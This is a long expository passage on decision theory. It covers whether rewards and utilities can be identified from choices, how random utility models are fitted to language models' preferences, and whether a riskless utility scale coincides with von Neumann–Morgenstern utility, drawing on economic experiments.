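If we know which actions are optimal in every state, almost any rewards are possible. In a deterministic environment, we can pick any number Ψ(s) as the best return available from each state s, as long as it is 0 once the outing is over. We then give each optimal action the reward Ψ(s) − γΨ(s′), and give every other action less than the formula gives for it. In the example above, Ψ was 10 for home, −4 for the café and 20 for the kiosk.

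### Moving rewards between steps

Even the exact return of every trajectory would not determine the rewards. Both columns below give the tea, coffee and milk trajectories returns of 3, 2 and 0:

| Step | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to café | −1 | 1 |
| Tea at the café | 8 | 4 |
| Milk at the café | 2 | −2 |
| Home to kiosk | −1 | −2 |
| Coffee at the kiosk | 6 | 8 |

Tea has a higher reward than coffee in the original column and a lower one in the altered column. The alteration is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied in 1999. We choose a number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, with 0 for states where the process has ended, and set

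R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The table uses potentials of 0 for home, 4 for the café and −2 for the kiosk. The reward for walking to the café therefore rises by half of 4, or 2, and the reward for ordering anything there falls by 4. Since the order comes one step later, discounting halves that loss to 2, and the two changes cancel.

The same cancellation happens at every intermediate state of a longer trajectory. After n steps, shaping has changed the return by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As n grows, the first term shrinks to zero, so the return of a whole trajectory changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. If home had a potential of 1, all three returns would fall by 1 and the ranking would stay the same.

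Skalse and colleagues prove that exact returns for all trajectories from the starting states determine the rewards up to shaping with a potential that is zero at those states. Data about whole trajectories therefore can't show whether the agent values the tea or the walk to the café. Rewards on steps the agent can never reach are also undetermined, here and in the results below.

### Rankings of trajectories and of fragments

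An observer is more likely to have comparisons than exact returns. In a common method of training AI systems, for instance, people watch two examples of behaviour and pick the better one. Suppose first that the comparisons contain no mistakes, so the trajectory with the higher return is always preferred. A fragment is a finite stretch of a trajectory that can start in any state and have any length, including zero.

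| Unlimited data | Changes to rewards that are never detectable | Further undetectable changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of whole trajectories (Theorem 3.11) | Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant; shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Some, in some environments |
| Ranking of fragments (Theorem 3.10) | Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant | In some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in order and leaves zero at zero |
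| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories (Theorem 3.12) | The same as for the ranking of whole trajectories | None |

In the café example, we can also lower the reward of coffee from 6 to 4. The return of the coffee trajectory falls from 2 to 1, and the ranking stays the same. Shaping and scaling could not produce this change, because they multiply every difference between returns by the same constant. Here the gap between tea and coffee doubles while the gap between coffee and milk halves.

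A ranking of whole trajectories contains more information when the agent faces the same options repeatedly. Suppose it chooses tea, coffee or milk every day forever, again with γ = 1/2. It is indifferent between tea today followed by milk forever, and coffee today and tomorrow followed by milk forever. Tea's advantage over milk must then be 1 + 1/2 times coffee's advantage over milk, so coffee's reward lies two thirds of the way from milk's to tea's. Every reward function that produces this ranking puts coffee at that point, so the rewards are unique up to unit and zero point. This is the method of measuring trade-offs between goods, with days in place of goods. As with goods, the scale is cardinal only if we assume a form for the agent's utility, here a discounted sum of rewards.

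Comparing fragments can also show where zero is, because the empty fragment has a return of zero. It can reveal shaping as well, because a fragment may stop in a state whose potential has not cancelled. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the lower-reward action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, which ties with taking the other action once. Any rewards that preserve this tie must have the same ratio, so only their unit can vary.

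Comparisons of sums are informative even without an exact tie. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an action has a reward of 2.5. It ranks above two steps with a reward of 1 each, which return 1.9, and below three such steps, which return 2.71. This ranking shows that the larger reward is between 1.9 and 2.71 times the smaller one. But if the agent makes one choice and then stops, no fragment contains more than one reward. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for tea, coffee and milk then give the same ranking of fragments as rewards of 3, 1 and 0.

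Preferences between lotteries remove this ambiguity, because the return is then the agent's VNM utility. Skalse and colleagues prove that positive affine transformations of the return correspond exactly to the shaping and scaling of rewards in the table.

### When transitions are random

In a deterministic environment, an agent needs only a ranking of trajectories, because it can pick the best one and follow it. If transitions are random, each action leads to a lottery over trajectories, and the best action depends on average returns.

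The ranking may not determine which option the agent should choose, as with the earlier coin toss between A and C. If a machine dispenses tea or milk with equal probability, the agent should buy coffee instead when tea, coffee and milk have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, but not when they have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Error-free comparisons of trajectories or fragments can't distinguish these cases. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the other kinds of data they study are enough to find an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same.

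A change of environment creates another problem, because a reward may depend on where a step ends. If the walk to the café always succeeds, the agent's behaviour can't reveal the reward for setting out and getting lost. If the agent later moves to a town where it gets lost one time in ten, the average reward for setting out depends on that unknown reward and could be any number. Theorem 4.2 generalises this to any data computable from the expected return of each action in each state, which includes the agent's optimal actions. For every action whose transition probabilities change, such data don't constrain the average reward in the new environment. The result would not hold if rewards depended only on the state and action.

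### What noise adds

An agent that sometimes chooses the worse option can reveal more than one that never does. Under the logistic rule, the probability of choosing trajectory x over trajectory y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(x) − G(y)))),

where β measures the agent's sensitivity to differences in return. Let β be 1. If the tea, coffee and milk trajectories have returns of 3, 2 and 0, the agent chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. If the returns are 3, 1 and 0, it does so 88% of the time. The ranking is the same, but the frequencies differ.

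We can solve the rule for the gap between returns:

G(x) − G(y) = (1/β) ln[P / (1 − P)], where P is the probability of choosing x over y.

An observer who sees unlimited choices between whole trajectories can recover every difference in return. By Theorem 3.9, these differences determine the rewards up to shaping with a potential that has the same value at every starting state. Choices between fragments determine the rewards completely (Theorem 3.8), because comparing a single step with the empty fragment gives the reward of that step. Both theorems assume β is known. If it isn't, the scale of the rewards can't be recovered, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

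Skalse and colleagues warn that these results depend heavily on the form of the noise. If an agent picks the better option 90% of the time no matter how much better it is, its choices reveal only its ranking. Less extreme departures from the logistic rule also matter. Suppose an agent prefers A to B 73% of the time and C to D 99.9% of the time. The gap in value between C and D is then about 6.9 times the gap between A and B under the logistic rule, but about 5.0 times under the normal distribution's curve.

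In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone supposed that each option's value fluctuates around an average, following a normal curve, and that a person chooses whichever option has the higher value at the moment. Such models are called random utility models, and the logistic rule is another example.

In 1958 Gérard Debreu showed that we can get a scale from choice frequencies without assuming a particular curve. His main condition is that if a person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d, they also choose a over c at least as often as b over d. If the set of options is rich enough, there is then a utility function u, unique up to unit and zero point, such that

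P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak developed experimental tests of such conditions in a 1959 paper. Debreu's theorem still relies on the idea that a more reliable choice reflects a larger difference in utility, which is doubtful in some cases. Almost everyone would choose $10.01 over $10 every time, yet the same people might hesitate between two very different holidays. Examples like this support Baccelli and Mongin's refusal to infer strength of preference from choice frequencies.

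### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Because language models' answers vary, researchers have applied random utility models to them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They generally asked each question ten times in each order. Following Thurstone, they gave each outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

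P(x over y) = F[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)],

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They then chose the means and standard deviations that best fitted the answers.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models, which Mazeika and colleagues take as evidence that coherent values emerge with scale. But they counted a prediction as correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean utility. Any increasing transformation of the means would score equally well, so the accuracy figures support a ranking of the outcomes but not the sizes of the gaps between them.

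The gaps between the means depend on the noise model. Suppose a model chooses tea over coffee 84% of the time, coffee over milk 84% and tea over milk 98%. If the three standard deviations are equal, coffee's mean is halfway between the other two. Standard deviations of 0 for tea, 0.75 for coffee and 1 for milk fit the same frequencies, but then the gap is 0.75 between tea and coffee and 1.25 between coffee and milk, so coffee is five eighths of the way from milk to tea. A larger set of outcomes constrains the standard deviations more tightly, but only if the noise is normal and independent.

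How researchers handle the order of the options also affects the gaps. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They conclude that answering "A" both times expresses indifference, and they average the two orders to get 50%. Averaging made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

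Averaging over both ways of labelling two options keeps them in the right order but can shrink the gap between them, so a strong label bias can make a real preference look like near indifference. Suppose a model follows the logistic rule with a preference of 1 for tea over coffee and a bias of 5 towards whichever option is labelled A. It chooses tea 99.8% of the time when tea is A and 1.8% when tea is B. The average is 51%, compared with 73% without the bias.

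Some of the paper's most striking numbers depend less on the noise model than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A ranking is enough to show that two sure outcomes are equally good. But they fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of N lives in each country and calculated the exchange rate from the curves, rather than looking for exact ties. The ranking might show only that one Japanese life falls between two of the American quantities, in which case the curve determines the figure within that range.

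Their main results rest on different foundations:

| Reported result | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The largest models' preferences form cycles less than 1% of the time | Choice frequencies |
| Fitted utilities predict larger models' choices better | The order of the fitted means |
| GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives | The order of the outcomes, with fitted curves to fill the gaps |
| More capable models have more similar utilities | The noise model, because the comparison uses the numerical values |
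| Larger models are more averse to large reversals of their preferences | The noise model, which determines how large a reversal is |
| Larger models value a lottery at close to the average utility of its prizes | The noise model and choices involving lotteries |

### Successors and critics

Later studies have used the same method on other subjects. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) collected ten answers for each of the 10,296 possible pairs of 144 scenarios. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), each of the 28 fitted rankings, one for each combination of model and subject, predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The study then tested whether the utilities affected behaviour by telling models that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked either high or low. It reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models'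 behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about whether the utilities belong to the model or to the situation. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated across seven languages and remained stable when they put the questions inside software engineering tasks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues instead that a model's deployment context reshapes its preferences and values.

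Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predict a model's answers better than one. They also challenge the noise model by testing strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that usually chooses x over y and y over z must choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly every model they tested violated this on nearly every subject, which rules out a single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise.

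This does not by itself refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because that model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose tea, coffee and milk have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0 and 0.5. Tea then beats coffee 63% of the time and coffee beats milk 98% of the time, but tea beats milk only 74% of the time. However, in any pair, the outcome with the higher mean must win more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B's cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman breaks that rule, so unequal noise can't explain it.

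If a model switches between rankings, its choice frequencies may not measure strength of preference at all. A model that ranks tea above coffee in 73% of its answers, and coffee above tea in the rest, chooses tea 73% of the time, however strong its preference is each time. Chawla and colleagues found a similar pattern in factual questions. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, two of its inferred rankings put Denver third, while its dominant ranking put Denver 41st. The mixed answers about Denver seem to reflect confusion between these rankings rather than a small difference in estimated population.

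Researchers can ask for amounts of money instead of inferring gaps from frequencies. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked for the most that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. If an offer's value is the value of the item minus its price, the two kinds of answer should agree. For example, if the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200, the offers should become equally good when the price of the first flight rises by $50.

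The answers often disagreed with each other, even after Ford and colleagues averaged 15 responses to each question. Five models failed the test of overall consistency in all nine groups of questions, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The best-fitting values differed from the average answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model. These judgments concern a described person's preferences rather than the model's own, but they show that a ranking can be usable even when the magnitudes are inconsistent.

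Lotteries provide a separate check on the scale. Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, among the outcomes and fitted utilities to them in the same way. They then compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its prizes. The difference shrank as models became more capable. This was also true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

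The noise model does not guarantee a close match, since cubing all the fitted means would preserve the ranking but break the match. A close match is therefore evidence that, for these outcomes, the scale inferred from inconsistent answers is similar to the one that governs choices under risk. But the evidence is mixed, as *Revealed Rationality* reports that Tak and colleagues also found widespread violations of the VNM axioms.

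## When uncertainty returns, does a scale found without it still apply?

Mazeika and colleagues could test their fitted utilities on lotteries because they had asked the language models about lotteries. We can't run that test on an agent that has chosen only among sure options. Its trade-offs between goods may still give it a utility scale, but that scale can fail to predict what the agent will do the first time it has to take a chance, even if the agent is perfectly coherent.

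### A deterministic world and a certain agent

In a deterministic world each action has only one possible outcome, but the agent may not know what it is. The results about sure options apply only when the agent is certain, meaning it gives probability 1 to a single outcome for each option.

The agent may not know some fact. Suppose a café has two identical flasks, one of tea and one of milk. The staff filled them this morning, so nothing random happens when the agent opens the left one. But if the agent thinks it equally likely to hold either drink, choosing that flask has the same expected utility as a coin toss between tea and milk. If the café also sells coffee, which the agent ranks between the two, the choice between coffee and the flask depends on whether coffee's utility is closer to that of tea or milk.

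An agent that knows every relevant fact may still be unable to work out the consequences. Chess involves no chance, and both players see the whole board, but a player offered a draw usually can't calculate how the game would end and has to judge how likely each result is. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a player who thinks the two equally likely should accept the draw only if it is worth at least 1/2. A player who must win to take the title may value a draw at almost 0, and one who needs only half a point may value it at almost 1, though both rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Probability theory gives every logical consequence of what we know a probability of 1, so a perfectly coherent player would never be unsure about a chess position. To apply expected-utility theory here, we have to treat a result the player can't calculate like a fact the player hasn't observed.

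The agent can also toss a coin. Even if physics settles how the coin will land, an agent that can't predict the result gains the option "tea if heads, milk if tails". But having a coin doesn't force the agent to reveal anything about its scale. The expected utility of a toss is an average of the utilities of its results, so it is never higher than the utility of the better result, and an agent that can have tea for certain takes it. We learn where coffee lies on the scale only if someone makes the agent choose between coffee and the toss, without the option of sure tea.

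Some uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. If the waiter has the same 1% chance of dropping any drink, independence means the agent can ignore the accident and choose the drink it ranks highest. If the waiter drops tea more often than coffee, the ranking alone may not determine the choice.

An agent can also be certain about outcomes that depend on chance. A traveller who never considers that a train might be late chooses as if every route had one outcome. Each route may in fact be a lottery over arrival times, but his choices reveal only how he ranks the arrivals he expects.

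### Preferences that nobody asks about

Suppose two agents have only ever chosen among tea, coffee and milk. One is a program that holds an ordered list of drinks and serves the highest one in stock. If we asked it to compare coffee with a coin toss between tea and milk, it would return an error. The other is a woman who has never gambled, but she would choose the coffee over the coin toss and could tell us at what odds she would change her mind.

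The woman and the program have identical records of choice. The program has no preferences over lotteries, so it has no VNM utility function. Whether the woman has one depends on what a preference is.

Behaviourists about preference hold that preferences are patterns in choice. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker recount in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (2005) that the economists' turn from introspection to observable choice had a parallel in psychology, where John Watson and B. F. Skinner promoted behaviourism. If only actual choices count, the woman has no more of a VNM utility than the program does, because no further fact determines which of the functions that fit her ranking is hers.

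A less strict behaviourist also counts the choices an agent would make if it had the chance. On this view, the program still has no VNM utility, but the woman has a definite one if her dispositions satisfy the axioms. Her dispositions may not be definite, however. If she would take the coffee when the waiter mentions the milk first, and the toss when he mentions the tea first, no single utility function describes what she would do.

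Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind, such as a comparative judgement, that explains choices and can exist without them. On this view, the woman may have a settled opinion about gambles that she never acts on. Mentalism therefore allows her to have a hidden VNM utility but doesn't guarantee it, because she may firmly rank three drinks and have no opinion about a 70% chance of tea.

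Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, raise a doubt that affects both camps. They think measuring someone's utility is closer to constructing a system of preferences than to describing one that already existed. Someone who has to learn what a 70% chance means before answering will end up with preferences over lotteries, but the lesson may have created them. If so, she had a definite VNM utility beforehand only if every reasonable way of teaching and questioning her would have led to the same answers.

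### One ranking, three responses to a gamble

A ranking of three drinks gives no scale, so the harder case is an agent whose trade-offs do give one. One such agent ranks bundles of x packets of tea and y packets of coffee by the product x × y. Its trade-offs fit the sum log x + log y, which spaces one, two and four packets of tea equally. With coffee fixed at one packet, the agent is offered a choice between two packets of tea for certain and an even chance of one packet or four.

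If the scale found under certainty were the VNM utility, the agent would be indifferent, because two packets lie exactly halfway. But two other VNM utilities in this table go with the same ranking of sure bundles:

| VNM utility | Two packets for sure | Even chance of one or four | Choice | Sure amount of tea as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x × y | 2 | 2.5 | The gamble | 2.5 packets |
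| log x + log y (base 2) | 1 | 1 | Indifferent | 2 packets |
| −1/(x × y) | −0.5 | −0.625 | Two packets | 1.6 packets |

All three functions rise whenever x × y rises, so the agents make the same choices among sure bundles, and any method of measuring trade-offs would give them the same scale.

Let v be the scale found under certainty. If the agent's VNM utility u ranks sure options as v does, then u = f(v) for some strictly increasing function f. Selden (2013), in *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence*, credits Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman with making this observation about bundles of goods in 1974. By the extension result, for every such f, some agent with VNM utility f(v) satisfies all four axioms. The table uses three such functions: 2ᵛ, v and −2⁻ᵛ.

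The ranking of sure bundles does constrain choices under risk, because it includes ties. Selden's Coherence axiom requires that replacing each prize in a lottery with an equally good one leaves the lottery exactly as good. All three agents in the table obey it. Selden also describes an agent that violates it, which values a lottery by multiplying the average of √x by the average of √y. This agent ranks sure bundles by x × y, and it maximises an expected utility whenever the amount of coffee is fixed. It finds the bundles (1, 1) and (4, 1/4) equally good, since each scores 1. But a coin toss between them scores 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, so the agent prefers the toss to having either bundle for certain. An agent can therefore have a consistent scale for sure bundles and satisfy the axioms when it gambles on one good at a time, yet violate them when it gambles on both.

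### When the two scales coincide

Bouyssou and Vansnick work out what it takes for u and v to be the same up to unit and zero point. They assume that differences in v represent the agent's comparisons between improvements, and that every lottery is exactly as good as some sure outcome, which is plausible for sums of money. The two scales then coincide if and only if the following condition holds:

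if y for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of x or z, then the step from z to y is as large as the step from y to x.

In other words, an outcome that is halfway between two others for gambling must also be halfway between them for comparing improvements. If the scales coincide, the condition holds. To show that the condition also makes them coincide, we pick two outcomes and set both scales to 0 at the worse and 1 at the better. Some outcome has u = 1/2, because an even chance of the two endpoints has a sure equivalent. By the condition, its v is also 1/2. Repeating this between the halfway point and each end shows that the scales agree at 1/4 and 3/4, then at every eighth, and so on. Any other outcome between the endpoints lies between the same two fractions on both scales, and we can make the fractions as close together as we like, so its u and v must be equal. The endpoints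 were arbitrary, so the argument covers the whole scale.

The agent with VNM utility log x + log y meets the condition, but the agent with VNM utility x × y doesn't. The second agent finds an even chance of one or four packets as good as 2.5 packets for certain, while the halfway point between one and four packets on v is two packets.

With only a few outcomes, the condition can hold because it never applies. Suppose tea, coffee and milk have VNM utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 but values of 1, 0.2 and 0 on the certainty scale. No drink is exactly as good as an even chance of the other two, so nothing violates the condition, yet coffee is above the midpoint on the VNM scale and below it on the certainty scale. For such cases Bouyssou and Vansnick give a stronger requirement. An even chance of x or w must be at least as good as an even chance of y or z exactly when x improves on y by at least as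 much as z improves on w. The algebra is the same as in the example of the housewife's appliances, with two coin tosses in place of two pairs of appliances.

Maurice Allais and David Bell independently proposed a weaker condition. If every prize in a gamble improves by the same amount on v, the sure outcome that is as good as the gamble should also improve by that amount. Allais claimed in 1979 that this condition makes u and v coincide. Bouyssou and Vansnick prove, for smooth utility functions of money, that the condition also allows u to be an exponential function of v, as Bell had stated.

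The three tea drinkers all meet Allais's condition, but u and v coincide for only one of them. Doubling the amount of tea always adds 1 to v, so we can test the condition by doubling both prizes. An even chance of two or eight packets is then worth 5, 4 and 3.2 packets to the three agents, twice as much as before.

Dyer and Sarin, in *Relative Risk Aversion* (1982), define an attitude to risk relative to strength of preference, by comparing the VNM utility with the scale v. The usual measure of risk aversion for money or goods is −u″/u′, which is positive when u is concave. Since u = f(v), differentiating twice gives

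−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ × (−f″/f′).

The term −v″/v′ reflects how quickly each extra unit loses value under certainty. The ratio −f″/f′ measures aversion to risk in v itself. For the agent with VNM utility x × y and one packet of coffee, u is x, so the left-hand side is 0 and the agent is neutral towards gambles in packets of tea. But if v is the natural logarithm of x, the terms on the right are 1/x and −1/x. The agent's love of risk in v exactly cancels the diminishing value of tea.

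### Is the difference an attitude to risk?

Bell and Raiffa, in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988), describe someone who is indifferent between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $5,000 or nothing. The gamble pays $2,500 on average, so this person would give up $1,000 of that average to avoid it. One possible reason is that going from nothing to $2,500 feels worth far more than going from $2,500 to $5,000, which Bell and Raiffa call strength of preference. Another is that the uncertainty makes the person nervous, which they call intrinsic risk aversion.

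We need v to divide the $1,000 between the falling value of money and nervousness. Suppose the person judges that going from nothing to $2,000 is as big an improvement as going from $2,000 to $5,000. If the VNM utility matched that judgement, the gamble would be worth $2,000. The falling value of money therefore explains $500 of the difference, and nervousness explains the other $500. If the halfway point were $1,500 instead, the falling value of money would explain the full $1,000.

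Moral philosophers care about this division because of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. A later, stronger version shows that if people maximise expected utility, then under weak assumptions a society that respects their unanimous preferences must rank policies by a sum of their VNM utilities. Harsanyi read this as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. That reading holds only if VNM utility measures welfare. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilitarians already have a notion of amounts of welfare that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk, and that Harsanyi had no reason to assume that people are neutral towards risks to their welfare.

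Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, develops this objection. Suppose you care only about a stranger's welfare. You know that the stranger is suffering, but not how badly, or whether they like or dislike taking risks. If VNM utility measured welfare, severe pain in someone who likes risk would sometimes be no worse than milder pain in someone who dislikes it. Cibinel thinks you should hope for less pain regardless, because a person's attitude to gambles doesn't affect how well off they are once the gamble is over. Cibinel admits that this argument isn't conclusive. It also relies only on a ranking of pains, since less pain is better than more however we measure the difference. It gives us a reason not to use attitudes to risk to judge who is better off, but it doesn't supply the independent scale of welfare that Sen and Weymark have in mind.

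The philosophers John Broome, Mathias Risse and Hilary Greaves, however, have suggested that amounts of welfare have no definite meaning until we tie them to u, the utility that explains choices under risk. If they are right, we can't ask whether someone is averse to risks in welfare, because we have no prior measure of welfare to compare with u.

The economists' version of this dispute began at a conference in Paris in 1952. Allais maintained that a scale of preference differences exists under certainty and that any VNM utility must coincide with it. Expected-utility theory would then be very restrictive, because it would rank lotteries only by the average of these psychological values, regardless of how widely they vary. Bouyssou and Vansnick recount two replies. Savage denied that such a scale existed or that anyone could determine it in practice. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa answered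 that the two functions have no reason to be identical, because one represents preferences between lotteries and the other represents comparisons of preference differences.

Mark Machina later illustrated Savage's doubt with one of Allais's survey questions, which asked whether people would prefer an inheritance of 400 million to one of 200 million more intensely than they would prefer 300 million to 100 million. Machina said he would respond by asking what the question meant.

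Bouyssou and Vansnick accept Luce and Raiffa's logical point but think that a rational person would find it hard to justify a gap between u and v. Such a person might cite regret, disappointment or the unpleasantness of waiting for a result. But the existing theories of regret and disappointment violate the expected-utility axioms, so someone who accepts those axioms can't use these theories to justify the gap. Bouyssou and Vansnick conclude that requiring u and v to coincide adds little to what the axioms already require.

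This puts the burden of proof in an odd place. The agents with VNM utilities x × y and −1/(x × y) satisfy every axiom without feeling any regret. Expected-utility theory doesn't require people to justify preferring tea to milk, and it is not clear why these agents should have to justify liking or disliking a spread in v.

The deniers can also point out that riskless scales depend on their format. We called the x × y agent risk-seeking because we measured it against the sum log x + log y. If we describe the same trade-offs with a product instead, u and v are identical and the agent is risk-neutral. To say that a person has an attitude to risk beyond the diminishing value of goods, we need a reason to think that differences, not ratios, measure how much better one thing is than another. Bell and Raiffa's gambler may provide one by telling us how large the improvements feel, but that evidence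 comes from introspection, not choices.

### Measuring both scales in the same people

Psychologists and decision theorists began to compare the two scales experimentally in the 1960s. Bouyssou and Vansnick report that most early studies found large differences between a person's VNM utility, u, and their scale of preference differences, v, and that people asked about these differences attributed them to special features of risk. But different ways of measuring u also gave different answers for the same person. In 1983 Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville found that these discrepancies were about as large as those between u and v, which makes a disagreement between u and v hard to interpret.

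Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker thought that the trouble lay in expected-utility theory. They used prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise, the theory gives the value

w(p)U(x) + (1 − w(p))U(y),

where w(p) is the weight the person puts on the probability p. Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) = p. Past experiments had found that people typically treat a probability of 1/3 as about 1/3, but a probability of 2/3 as only about 0.51.

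Abdellaoui and colleagues interviewed 47 economics students at a French university, after dropping three who had not understood the instructions. The sums were in French francs, at about six to the dollar. They first measured utility with gambles, by finding the amount t₁ that made these two gambles equally good:

- a 1/3 chance of t₁, otherwise 1,000 francs
- a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs, otherwise 2,000 francs.

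They then replaced the 5,000 francs with t₁, looked for the next amount, t₂, and continued this way up to t₆. In every question, the increase in the larger prize makes up for the same loss of 1,000 francs in the smaller prize. The increases must therefore be equal in utility, whatever weight the person puts on a 1/3 chance.

The students also compared improvements with no gamble involved. The computer showed two changes, such as going from 5,000 francs to 6,800 and going from 6,800 to 14,800, and asked which was more important. By adjusting the amounts, the experimenters found a series of steps that each student judged to be as large as the step from 5,000 to t₁. The average amounts were:

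| Utility | From gambles (francs) | From comparing improvements (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The first two rows match by design. None of the other five differences was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.118 and 0.211. Both methods gave steps that grew as the sums increased, so each extra amount of money added less value, and this decline was similar on both scales.

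Finding no difference is weak evidence if the experiment could not have detected one, so Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 34 of the students what sure amount was as good as a 2/3 chance of t₆ and a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs. The average answer was 13,329 francs. Under expected utility this amount has a utility of 2/3, but the first method had found that 18,023 francs has that utility, and the difference was highly significant. If students treated the 2/3 chance as 0.51, the amount they named has a utility of only 0.51, which the first method assigned to about 14,500 francs, and the remaining difference was not significant. Answers to similar questions with a 1/3 chance agreed with the other methods without any correction.

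The agreement is less complete than it looks. The comparisons of improvements gave higher amounts at all five steps, by up to 12.5%. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that students gave too much weight to the starting amounts, and errors carry forward because each question builds on the last answer. The sums were hypothetical because paying students thousands of francs per answer was not feasible. The correction assumed the same probability weights for everyone. With another method, whose noisier results the paper only summarises, applying prospect theory increased the disagreement.

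The two main methods also resemble each other. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that someone who sees the same loss of 1,000 francs in every gamble may well answer by asking which increase in the other prize feels equally large. It is therefore unsurprising that the two methods' results match, but this doesn't explain why the answers about sure amounts agreed as well.

More importantly, the scale that matched the riskless one was not a VNM utility, because a person who treats a 2/3 chance as 0.51 violates independence. The experiment supports dividing these students' attitudes into a single scale for money and a separate way of weighing chances. An agent that satisfies the VNM axioms can't weigh chances in this way, so any attitude to risk it has must appear in u. The match therefore gives us no reason to expect u and v to coincide for such an agent.

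Outside the laboratory, *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* studied how 253 farmers dealt with uncertain prices. It measured the farmers' scales for attitude to risk and strength of preference in two consecutive years, and found that the two were distinct.

### Risk and time

Comparisons of improvements rely on introspection, but choices over time can give a riskless scale from behaviour. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, compared such a scale with utility under risk in two experiments, one with 68 students in Rotterdam and the other in Paris. For risk, they asked which sure amount was as good as a gamble. For time, they asked which amount G, paid now, was as good as receiving y now and x later. If people add up discounted utilities, then

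U(G) = U(y) + δU(x),

where δ is the weight of the later date. Varying x and y while keeping the dates fixed reveals the shape of U. If U is a straight line, for example, an extra €10 now always raises G by €10. If U is concave, it raises G by more, because G is larger than y and money is worth less at the margin there.

For gains, utility was concave under risk but linear over time. For losses, it was convex or linear under risk but concave over time. How curved a student's utility was for gambles was also uncorrelated with how curved it was for delayed payments. Most students weighed losses more heavily than gains in both settings, and more so under risk, but the strength of this tendency was also uncorrelated across the two settings.

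The economist Stephen Cheung pointed out that the two procedures measure curvature over different ranges of money, because the sure equivalent of a gamble always lies between its prizes, whereas G can be larger than both x and y. *Eliciting Utility Curvature in Time Preference* (Cheung, 2019) instead used matching choices for risk and time. In the risk task, people chose between a gamble that paid $17 or $20 and one that paid $1 or $38, with varying probabilities. In the time task, the same sums were paid on two dates, and the later date varied. Cheung also used several lists of choices that differed in how evenly the options spread the money, to separate concave utility, which favors an even spread, from impatience, which favors early payment. Utility over time was concave, but far closer to a straight line than utility under risk, and the two were again uncorrelated across individuals.

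The riskless scales come from different questions, so these results don't refute the agreement that Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker found. Both time studies assume that the value of a series of payments is a sum over dates. People can also save or borrow, so they need not spend a payment on the date they receive it. Someone who plans to spread their spending anyway has little reason to want the payments spread evenly, and this would make utility over time look straighter than it is.

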